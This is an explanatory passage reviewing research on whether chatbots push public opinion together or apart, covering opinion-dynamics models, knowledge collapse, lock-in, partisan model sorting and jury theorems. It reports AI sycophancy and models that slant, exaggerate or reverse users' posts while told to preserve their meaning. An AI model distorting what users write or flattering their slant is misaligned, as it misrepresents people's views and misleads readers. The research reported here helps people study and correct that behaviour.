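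The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by checking for phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress used more often in 2021, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants". They classified commenters as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by their average score between June and the start of December 2021. To allow for seasonal patterns, they compared the change in comments after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date in 2021.

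Comments by liberal-leaning authors became more liberal than in the previous year, and those by conservative-leaning authors became more conservative. Wang and colleagues say the effect was large enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They also found that comments became slightly less hostile and toxic.

The researchers acknowledge that comments can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, and that their measure of polarization is relative to 2021. Separating the two years shows how much the 2021 baseline matters.

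| Authors | Change in score after 30 November 2021 | Change in score after 30 November 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Comments barely changed after ChatGPT's launch. Almost all of the estimated effect comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre.

The way the researchers classified authors could have produced that movement. Someone who happened to write "gun violence" a few times in autumn 2021 could be classified as liberal-leaning for that reason alone, and would probably use such phrases less often in the following months. This effect, called regression to the mean, would be strong in the 2021 comparison because the autumn "before" period fell entirely within the months used to classify people. It would be much weaker a year later.

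Other results are also consistent with regression to the mean, which should be strongest among people who rarely comment, since a few phrases can determine how the researchers classify them. In the comparison year, comments by less active authors moved towards the centre three to four times as much as comments by the most active authors. The estimated effect of ChatGPT was also about four times as large for the less active authors. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that less active authors relied more on ChatGPT, noting that their comments became longer and more like machine-written text relative to the previous year.

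The researchers also repeated the analysis with false launch dates, which should have produced effects close to zero. Moving the launch six months or a year earlier instead produced effects of roughly similar size in the opposite direction. They argue that this rules out an existing trend towards polarization. But it also shows that the method can produce an effect of this size that ChatGPT could not have caused.

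ChatGPT may have affected political discussion, but this study can't separate such an effect from the results of its design. A better test would classify authors using comments from well before both periods.

Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy, because comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to match the slant of whatever they were replying to. But they had no direct record of who had used AI, so they relied on an older detection program. It gave the average comment only a 29% probability of being written by a human, even though three quarters of the period they studied came before ChatGPT existed. They treated the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted. These comments were also longer, which gave them more room to repeat phrases from the discussion.

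The way the researchers classified authors is less likely to explain the decline in hostility, because hostility barely changed in the comparison year. However, most of the "before" period fell during the campaign for the US midterm elections of 8 November 2022, and people may have calmed down afterwards. The researchers tested false launch dates for political slant but not for civility. Hostility also fell among comments that looked human-written. The researchers interpret this as people adopting a politer tone from AI-assisted comments, but the end of a campaign would have the same effect. The fall in hostility was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations, and the evidence for a fall in toxicity was weaker.

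### Whole populations

None of these studies followed a representative sample of a country over time, so they can't show whether chatbots have changed how much people's opinions differ in a population. The Pew and Reuters Institute surveys record how many people use chatbots, but the published figures don't compare how much users' opinions differed before and after they started using them. The experiments measured opinions or decisions in a single sitting, mostly within minutes of a conversation.

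Ordinary opinion polls would be too small to reliably detect the effect at current levels of use. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the first section's example, where a random 8% of people consult a chatbot, researchers would need two polls of nearly 50,000 people each. If they found no convergence in ordinary polls, that would therefore be weak evidence that opinions had not converged.

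A panel that interviews the same people repeatedly would need fewer participants, because it could measure how each person's opinions changed. But people who use chatbots for news tend to be younger and more partisan than those who don't. If users' opinions drew closer together over a year, the cause might be a quieter political season, which would affect strong partisans the most, rather than the chatbots. An election campaign might likewise move their opinions apart.

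Researchers could avoid this problem by giving a random half of a panel free access to a chatbot, or encouraging that half to use one for news, and comparing the two halves months later. They would need to report the standard deviation of opinions and the partisan gap as well as the average. They would also need to ask people to explain their views in their own words, since people who still disagree about a policy may have started to give the same reasons.

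## Can small shifts grow through social networks and retraining?

Experiments on chatbots usually measure effects only on the people who use them. But those people talk to others, and AI companies may train their next models on what people write. A shift too small to notice in one person could grow in either way, or die out. Nobody has tracked this across a whole population, so researchers rely on mathematical models and simulations whose conclusions depend on a few numbers, many of which are guesses.

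### Averaging opinions with neighbours

A common starting point is an equation by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. Each person has an initial opinion, which never changes, and a current opinion, which does. In every round, people average their initial opinion with the opinions that their neighbours in a social network express:

*x* = λ*x*₀ + (1 − λ)*y*.

Here *x* is the person's new opinion, *x*₀ is their initial one, and *y* is the average opinion their neighbours express, weighted by each neighbour's influence. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the person's stubbornness. Suppose opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Someone who started at 0.2, has a stubbornness of 0.3 and hears an average of 0.6 moves to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. The neighbours update too, and the rounds continue until opinions settle. Stubbornness preserves some of the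 disagreement in a connected group, which would normally end up in complete agreement if nobody were stubborn.

*Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that this is the only model of its kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. However, *Towards Consensus* (2022) points out that neighbours in the model always draw closer together, while real people who meet a very different opinion may keep their own or hold it more strongly.

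Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI that edits people's posts before their neighbours read them. LinkedIn offered a feature like this for more than two years. If a person's opinion is *x*, their neighbours see

*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν.

The AI pulls every post towards its neutral point, ν (the Greek letter nu), where posts stay unchanged. Each post moves a fraction 1 − *m* of the way there. With *m* = 0.8 and ν = 0.6, a post at 0.2 moves to 0.28 and a post at 0.9 moves to 0.84. In effect, everyone gains an extra neighbour whose opinion stays at ν.

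### How AI edits change a post's meaning

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that real models added a slant when nine of them reworked old Twitter posts and short arguments under instructions to preserve the meaning. They measured the slant by scoring each text from 0 to 1 by how similar it was to typical posts for and against the topic. This method agreed with human labels for about 87% of the original Twitter posts.

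Some edits changed which side the post was on. The table shows how often this happened with Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | GPT: against to in favour | GPT: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
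| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Random scoring errors would not be so lopsided. But some of these reversals are misreadings that a user would catch. One model rewrote a sarcastic post about cracking ice, tagged as a climate change hoax, as an earnest post about new research on Arctic ice. Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversals out of their main analysis because they thought few people would publish them. Even without reversals, Gemma had a statistically significant slant on all six Twitter topics, towards "in favour" on every one except atheism.

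The scores only roughly measure how strong an opinion is. For example, a joke about perhaps becoming a vicar was scored as a post against atheism, and a livelier version of the joke was scored as more strongly against it. Human readers are a better test, and they noticed something different.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. They judged writers to be 4.5 points more extreme (out of 100) and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped.

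So the AI made people on both sides of the proposals sound further from the middle, while the equation above assumes it pulls everyone towards one point. The same model could do both by exaggerating opinions in general and favouring one side on a particular topic.

The writers did little to correct this. They edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. Warning a new group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't make them edit more. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. Röttger and colleagues then had the AI draft several versions and chose the one closest to the writer's likely stance, which cut the exaggeration by about half. But writers preferred the AI's version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%, so a company that reduced the exaggeration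 might make its product less popular.

### When a slant grows and when it shrinks

Suppose everyone in the network is equally stubborn, everyone has the same total influence, and AI edits every post. The average opinion that people hear is then the average opinion that people express after editing. Once opinions have settled, another round leaves the average *x̄* where it is, so

*x̄* = λ*x̄*₀ + (1 − λ)[*mx̄* + (1 − *m*)ν],

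where *x̄*₀ is the average initial opinion. Without AI (*m* = 1), the solution is *x̄* = *x̄*₀, so conversation alone doesn't move the average. With AI, collecting the *x̄* terms and subtracting *x̄*₀ gives

*x̄* − *x̄*₀ = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)) × (1 − *m*)(ν − *x̄*₀).

The last part, (1 − *m*)(ν − *x̄*₀), is the one-off bias, or how far a single round of editing moves the average post. The fraction before it is the amplification factor.

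For example, let the average initial opinion be 0.40, with ν = 0.60 and *m* = 0.8. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If stubbornness is 0.3, the average opinion rises to 0.428 after one round, 0.444 after two and 0.452 after three, because people pass on part of the earlier shift and the AI adds to it each time. The total shift levels off at 0.064, which is 0.7/0.44 = 1.59 times the one-off bias. If stubbornness is 0.6, the total shift is only 0.024, or 0.4/0.68 = 0.59 times the one-off bias. For this AI, the two are equal when stubbornness is about 0.44.

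Even in the worst case the growth has a limit. As stubbornness approaches zero, the average approaches ν and stops there.

Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't measure how stubborn people really are. In the British persuasion experiments, a chatbot trying to persuade people moved someone in the middle of the scale about 19% of the way to its own position. If people gave similar weight to everything they hear from others, stubbornness (λ) would be about 0.8 and the 0.04 bias would shrink to about 0.01. This may overstate stubbornness, because friends and relatives have years to influence someone, while a chatbot in an experiment has minutes. But this estimate gives no reason to assume that networks amplify a slant.

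### The average can move while the spread stays the same

The amplification factor applies to the average shift in opinion. The effect on the spread of opinions is easiest to see in a fully mixed population, where everyone hears the average expressed opinion. The second term of the equation is then the same for everyone, so people's final opinions differ only because their initial opinions did. The final spread is therefore λ times the initial spread, whether or not AI edits the posts.

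The five people from the first section start with opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stubbornness of 0.3 and no AI, conversation brings them to 0.38, 0.44, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62. If an AI with *m* = 0.8 and ν = 0.7 edits their posts, they end up at 0.44, 0.50, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.68. The AI moves everyone up by 0.06, but the standard deviation is 0.085 in both cases, so they converge only because they talk to one another.

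The result is different in a divided population, where AI editing can narrow the gap between camps. Suppose two camps have average opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, and people hear only their own camp. Without AI, the gap stays at 0.6. If the same AI edits both camps' posts with *m* = 0.8, the gap is multiplied by λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)), which is 0.68 here, and falls to 0.41. Matthews and Williams expect this kind of convergence, which is strongest where people rarely talk to the other side.

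However, the calculation assumes that editing moderates what people say. If editing exaggerates their views, as readers in Röttger's study perceived, *m* is above 1. With *m* = 1.1 and a neutral point of 0.5, the gap between the same two camps would grow from 0.6 to 0.78. The effect of AI editing on the gap may therefore depend more on whether it moderates or exaggerates posts than on which side it favours.

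### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the process on records of who was connected to whom on Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, because real networks are neither fully mixed nor split into two sealed camps. The Twitter network had 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They gave each simulated user an initial opinion near 0.25 or 0.75 and a stubbornness close to a chosen average. They picked a random share of users whose posts would always go through Gemma, and used curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits instead of the straight-line formula.

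When 40% of users initially leaned in favour of abortion, average opinion stayed on the "against" side if nobody used AI, and became more favourable as the share of AI users rose. The shift was largest when users were not very stubborn, initial opinions were almost evenly divided, and the AI favoured the minority side. When 60% of users relied on AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

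In the simple formula, the amplification factor is always below (1 − λ)/λ, so the maximum of 8.9 would require people to give their own initial opinion a weight (λ) of about 10% or less. The fitted curves aren't bound by this limit, but the simulations also produced larger shifts when users were less stubborn. A large factor doesn't necessarily mean a large shift. If λ is 0.1 and the AI barely edits (*m* = 0.98), the formula gives a factor of 7.6, but with a neutral point 0.2 away from the average, opinion moves by only 0.03.

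The simulations left out newspapers and people outside the network, and they assumed that AI edited every post by AI users. Someone who follows an account may also see its posts without being influenced by them. These simplifications could make the effect look too large. The simulations could also understate it, because they gave edited posts no extra persuasive power, while in Röttger's study AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points out of 100 further than human-written ones. The simulations are good evidence that a slant can spread through a realistic network, but their estimates of the effect's size mostly depend on how stubborn the simulated users were assumed to be and how much they were assumed to use AI.

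### Knowledge collapse

The AI in these simulations never changes, but companies keep training new models, and some of the text they use now comes from older models or from people who consulted one. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, explored how this loop might narrow what a society knows. Rare ideas could disappear even if people kept disagreeing about the common ones.

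Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something and how. They can sample from the whole curve, which takes more effort, like reading a book or visiting an archive. They can also use AI, which takes less effort but samples only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, a little over half of the curve. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People are rewarded for bringing public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek out neglected rare ideas if they notice how valuable those ideas are.

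Every ten rounds, a new generation treats the existing public knowledge as complete, and the AI's range narrows to match. Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the true curve on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper.

Without the generations, public knowledge lost some of the rare ideas in its tails and then stabilised. The "collapse" therefore comes from the assumption that each generation mistakes what it inherits for everything there is to know. How often generations changed made little difference, but how much the AI cut off mattered a great deal. When it kept everything within two standard deviations of the mean, the effect was minimal. People could also offset a large discount by learning quickly that rare ideas were worth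 more.

None of these numbers comes from observing people, and Peterson calls the bell curve a metaphor. The cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations looks too severe for the best current models, since Wright and colleagues found that GPT-5's claims were only about 16% less diverse than those in 40 web pages. It may be more realistic for weaker models, whose answers were much less diverse.

Companies could try to break the loop by keeping AI-written text out of their training data and search results. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains why this might not be enough. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article around its list, the article is human-written but its content comes from the AI, so software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag it. Writers caused a similar problem when they all relied on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper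 to produce.

A newer theory, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, is about effort rather than narrow answers. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. If an AI gives them advice tailored to their situation, they make less effort and this shared knowledge grows more slowly. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) considers this a real risk but objects that the result depends on how much less effort people make as AI advice improves, which the first paper did not measure. It also criticises the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge itself, which is increasingly hard to defend.

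People can also check what the AI tells them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of an AI that follows the average of a population's beliefs. Easy copying from this AI didn't make the population better off in the long run, because people who copy add nothing new. Copying did help when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after copying had failed. This remedy seems less suited to contested issues, because someone who copies a wrong belief about immigration, unlike someone who copies a bad recipe, may never get a clear sign that it is wrong.

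### Locking in a false belief

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and AI can remove rare ideas and can also make a whole population confident of something false.

In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many jobs a policy would cost. Each person keeps receiving new but imperfect evidence. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and people update their beliefs based on that report. They mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its report is partly based on what they told it. As a result, they count the same evidence twice, tell the AI about their increased confidence, and count the evidence again in the next round.

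Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives to the AI's. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by *n* × *a* × *b*. If this product is below 1, the old evidence fades and new evidence leads everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the population is certain to settle on a wrong number. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when *a* and *b* are both 0.1.

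Qiu and colleagues warn against taking this literally, because people give less weight to each individual in a large group. A poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. A literal reading would make lock-in almost unavoidable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even if *a* and *b* were tiny. If the weight the AI gives each user instead fell in proportion to the number of users, so that *n* × *a* stayed at 1, lock-in would occur only if *b* were above 1, meaning that people trusted the AI's belief more than their own. Nobody has measured either weight for a real chatbot.

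The researchers also simulated the loop with a language model. GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and the authority they consulted. The authority was supposedly an expert, but its only information was what those 100 people believed. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. In a group divided over whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, the average opinion moved from near 0.5 to around 0.9. But the simulated people received no new evidence and followed instructions about how far to trust the authority, so this mostly shows what the loop does when nothing interrupts it.

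Evidence from actual users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues used an earlier release of WildChat, with about 838,000 conversations, to measure how varied users' own messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in their main measure turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the arrival of different people hadn't caused the changes. All six estimates pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant.

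Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A newer version may simply have suited different tasks. The topics people ask a chatbot about also don't reliably show what they believe, since someone may ask ten questions about abortion in a month without changing their mind.

### When users choose AI products by politics

Lock-in across a whole population requires either one AI that learns from everyone or rival AIs that learn from similar people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if Democrats and Republicans prefer different products and each product learns from its own users.

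Some evidence suggests that people sort themselves in this way. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10 percentage points at first and 20 points in a later task that paid participants for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

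Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback then drives models apart by training pairs of identical open models on simulated ratings based on Pew surveys. One copy learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from one that was 90% Republican. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In all five runs with each model, the copies differed on average in the expected political direction. For Qwen, this was true even on subjects left out of the training.

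A 90/10 audience is far more partisan than the experiment on choices suggests, and Törnberg and colleagues describe it as a stress test. With milder training, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Companies could also prevent most of the divergence by pooling feedback. In a single test with an even smaller Qwen model, disagreement fell from 32% when each copy learned from its own audience to 4% when both learned from the general population.

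The researchers then simulated 5,000 users who chose among four similar AI models based on political fit. Each model moved towards the average feedback of its users, while a second force pulled all four back towards a shared baseline. Small initial differences between the models attracted slightly different users, whose feedback widened those differences. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, the differences largely stopped growing.

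Whether the spiral starts depends on how strongly users react to political differences between chatbots, which can't be determined from the experiment on choices. A 10-point partisan difference could mean that people are very sensitive to small differences between chatbots or only mildly sensitive to big ones. The models drift apart at some plausible levels of sensitivity but not at others.

Even if they do, people's opinions wouldn't necessarily follow, because each model moves towards its users' average, not beyond it. If each party in the first section's example gets a chatbot that replies at exactly that party's average, the partisan gap stays at 60. With Burn-Murdoch's 20% weight, the standard deviation falls slightly, from 28.3 to 27.8, because each party becomes more uniform. Political sorting could therefore cancel the convergence between parties that a shared chatbot would bring,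 but the parties would move apart only if something else pushed them, such as users rewarding answers more extreme than their own views.

### Which numbers come from people

Simulations are an imperfect substitute for missing measurements of real people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) ran 50,000 group discussions in which language models played both the people and the AI they consulted. The simulated participants rated controversial statements on a five-point scale over several rounds. A neutral AI that knew nothing about them shifted the group's average rating by 0.07 points in mixed groups and by 0.12 in groups of similar people, where it pulled opinions back towards the middle. An AI that disagreed with participants shifted the average by 0.12 points in mixed groups, or by 0.21 when it had a profile of each person.

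These findings come from simulated users and may not apply to people. For example, giving the AI a personal profile had a large effect in the simulation, but in the British persuasion experiments, information about the user added only 0.4 points out of 100. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

The table shows where each study's main numbers come from.

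| Study | Measured in people | Measured in AI models | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Who is connected to whom online | Slant of the edits | Stubbornness, initial opinions, share of users relying on AI |
| Peterson | Nothing | Diversity of answers, in one illustrative example | Price of AI knowledge, how much AI cuts off, speed of learning, generations |
| Qiu and colleagues | Variety of users' messages, but not their trust in AI | Opinion shifts among simulated people | Trust in both directions, failure to notice double counting |
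| Törnberg and colleagues | Partisan differences in choosing AI products, tendency to return to one | Response to simulated partisan feedback | How different the products seem to users, strength of the pull to a shared baseline |
| Grisold and Schneider | Nothing | Simulated conversations | That simulated people react like real ones |

Researchers could measure some of the missing numbers fairly directly. Törnberg and colleagues suggest letting people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without telling them which is which. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for a random group of users, so that researchers could track how those users' beliefs change. Chatbot companies could do the same on a much larger scale, and they already know when each update happened and which users' feedback went into it.

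## Would more agreement help or harm the search for truth?

If chatbots did make opinions more alike, people's collective decisions might get worse. The classic argument for this comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each member has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, regardless of whether the others do. Condorcet showed that the majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows.

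The condition about errors, known as independence, rarely holds. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have heard the same lying witness or learned the same misleading concepts (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the condition "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. A chatbot that millions of people consult would give voters one more source of shared error.

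### 101 voters and one source

Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the rest. A majority needs at least 51 correct votes, and the probability of getting them is

Σ C(101, *j*) × 0.6^*j* × 0.4^(101 − *j*), summed from *j* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of 101. The answer is about 98%.

Now suppose everyone instead copies a source that is right 80% of the time. Each voter is more accurate than before, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because whenever the source is wrong, every voter is wrong too.

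The majority loses most of its advantage long before everyone follows the source. If 30 of the 101 people follow it, the other 71 vote independently. When the source is right, a correct majority needs only 21 of those 71 votes, which is almost certain. When the source is wrong, a correct majority needs 51 of the 71. On average only about 43 will be correct, and the chance of reaching 51 is about 3%. The majority is therefore right 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 81% of the time. If only 10 people follow the source, the other 91 outvote it in 81% of the cases where it is wrong, and the majority is right about 96% of the time overall.

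| Voters who copy the source | Majority right, if the source is right 80% of the time | Majority right, if the source is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 96% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 81% | 99% |
| All 101 | 80% | 99% |

Copying a source that is right 99% of the time does no harm, because the source is more reliable than the majority view of people who judge independently. Even then, the group does best when only a few people copy the source and the rest can correct some of its mistakes.

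If independent voters are right 60% of the time and a share *f* of the electorate copies a source that is wrong, the share of correct votes is 0.6 × (1 − *f*), which falls below half once *f* exceeds one sixth. With millions of voters, the majority is almost always right below that threshold and almost always wrong above it. The 8% of Americans who told Pew they were asking chatbots about the election would be below the threshold even if they all copied the answers. The 60% who read AI search summaries would be far above it if they all copied them, but the persuasion experiments suggest that most would keep their opinion.

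Using several chatbots helps only if they make different mistakes. If equal numbers of voters follow each of three chatbots, and each chatbot is right 80% of the time independently of the others, the majority of voters is right about 90% of the time. The more the chatbots share their errors, the closer that figure falls to 80%.

All of this assumes that people are right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, the independent majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and copying the source that is right 80% of the time would be much more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that generally competent people can do worse than chance on questions where the available evidence misleads. On such questions, independent voters reliably reach the wrong answer.

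### Hearing the other side

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended disagreement on the grounds that the accepted opinion might be false, and that even if it is true, people who never hear it challenged hold it as a "dead dogma", forgetting the reasons for it and eventually even what it means. He wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the arguments are on one side.

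Mill also thought people must hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and will defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers. A chatbot's paragraph for each side doesn't meet this standard, because the same chatbot writes both without believing either in the way Mill had in mind.

Mill anticipated the reply that ordinary people can leave objections to specialists. He answered that specialists still need opponents who are free to raise those objections. This is a good defence of free debate among specialists, but it gives less reason to want the whole public to disagree.

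People in a society can also disagree without listening to each other. Mill estimated that 99 in 100 educated people, in a country full of religious and political dispute, had never put themselves in their opponents' position. If he was right, a population can hold many different opinions and still get little benefit from them. For Mill, the benefit depends on each person meeting a strong case against their own view.

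Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that human well-being can almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that nobody disputes any longer, so he did not regard agreement as a loss overall. But he regretted that settled questions no longer give people practice in defending their beliefs, and he wanted teachers to invent a substitute for the missing opponent.

### Dividing the work of research

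Disagreement can also help a community discover things nobody knows yet. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in the 1780s choosing between two theories of combustion. If the evidence favours one theory by 51 to 49 and every chemist rationally backs it, nobody works on the other, which has almost as good a chance of being true. Kitcher thinks it was useful that Joseph Priestley kept defending the older phlogiston theory after most chemists had given it up, even though he was probably unreasonable to do so.

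Kitcher turns this into a model. Suppose *N* scientists can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. If *n* of them use method *i*, it succeeds with probability

*pᵢ*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *pᵢ* is the method's best possible chance and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work. Take 20 scientists, *k* = 0.2, and best chances of 50% and 30%. If all 20 choose the better method, they succeed 49% of the time. If 11 use it and 9 use the other, the chance that one of the methods works is 70%. The last few workers on a crowded method add almost nothing, while the first few on a neglected one add a lot.

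Selfish scientists can end up close to this split. If they care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it, some will move to the less crowded method. In this example they settle with 14 on one method and 6 on the other, which gives a 68% chance of success.

One reply is that scientists can work on different theories even if they all agree on which is more likely to be true. Kitcher objects that people who want true beliefs for themselves have little reason to spend years on a theory they think is false. They would do so only if they cared about what the community finds out, or about prizes. But since such motives exist, the reply seems largely right about the general public. Most people aren't choosing a research programme, so their agreement about continental drift or vaccines doesn't stop specialists from testing alternatives, unless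 it also cuts off the funding.

A related danger is that a community settles on an answer too early. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives the example of four doctors who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two who put it above 50% try the new treatment. It is better, but by bad luck both get slightly discouraging results. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic doctor puts the chance at 46%, so nobody tries the treatment again and nobody discovers the mistake. If she had seen only her own result, she would have put the chance at 56% and run another trial.

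In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members saw everyone's results agreed faster but were wrong more often than groups arranged in a circle, where members saw only their neighbours' results. When everyone in the circle could also see one particular member's results, the group fell in between. A chatbot that passes on everyone's findings would make a community more like the fully connected groups.

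*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with different numbers and found that this effect is fragile. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. When the new one worked 51% of the time, the circle's advantage in a group of six was only about 2 percentage points, and at 53% it disappeared. The advantage also shrank when the simulated researchers collected more data in each round. The paper concludes that limiting communication is poor advice, because a community rarely knows whether its problem is hard enough for this to help, and because there are better ways to improve its chances of finding the right answer.

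They do accept the more general finding that variety of opinion helps, as long as it eventually ends. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes a later paper in which Zollman warns that limited information and stubborn starting beliefs together make disagreement last too long, and the group does worse than with either alone. *Better than Best* describes another way to delay agreement. In its simulations, groups whose members switched to any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

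These models apply to public opinion when the evidence comes from trying policies. If every city becomes convinced that rent caps fail, no city will try one, and nobody will learn whether a better design would have worked. The models apply less well to questions such as whether a vaccine is safe, because researchers keep collecting data whatever the public believes.

### Do diverse groups beat the best individuals?

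In simulations published in 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a group of problem solvers picked at random often did better than a group of the best individual solvers. The solvers looked for the highest number on a large circle of random numbers. Each had a few fixed step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 10 places ahead, and moved whenever a step led to a higher number. When one got stuck, the next continued from the same spot. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random group was more likely to include a solver whose steps led to a higher number. Hong and Page also proved that the random group wins under certain conditions.

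The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem establishes very little because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The assumptions guarantee that wherever the search is stuck short of the best answer, somebody in the pool can improve on it, so a large enough random group is certain to succeed. The "best" group, by contrast, consists of copies of a single solver who sometimes fails. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the benefit of adding randomness to a search, which computer scientists already knew about, and had little to do with diversity among people.

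Thompson's criticism undermines the slogan that diversity beats ability. Success on one part of a circle of random numbers does little to predict success on the next, whereas a good doctor's skill carries over from patient to patient. The criticism doesn't, however, refute the simpler point that ten people with the same blind spot are little better than one.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

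In the example of the 101 voters, each voter gains by copying the source, but the group loses. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows the same conflict in hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

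If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had its own evaluator, it would usually get that evaluator's first choice, and it might find a good candidate the other ranking had missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

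The loss from sharing an algorithm can be tiny. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. Human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In a standard model of ranking errors (the Mallows model), both firms choose the algorithm, and their two hires are worth a combined 2.472 on average. With human evaluators, the total would have been 2.483, or about 0.5% more. If the algorithm were much more accurate, both firms would be better off using it.

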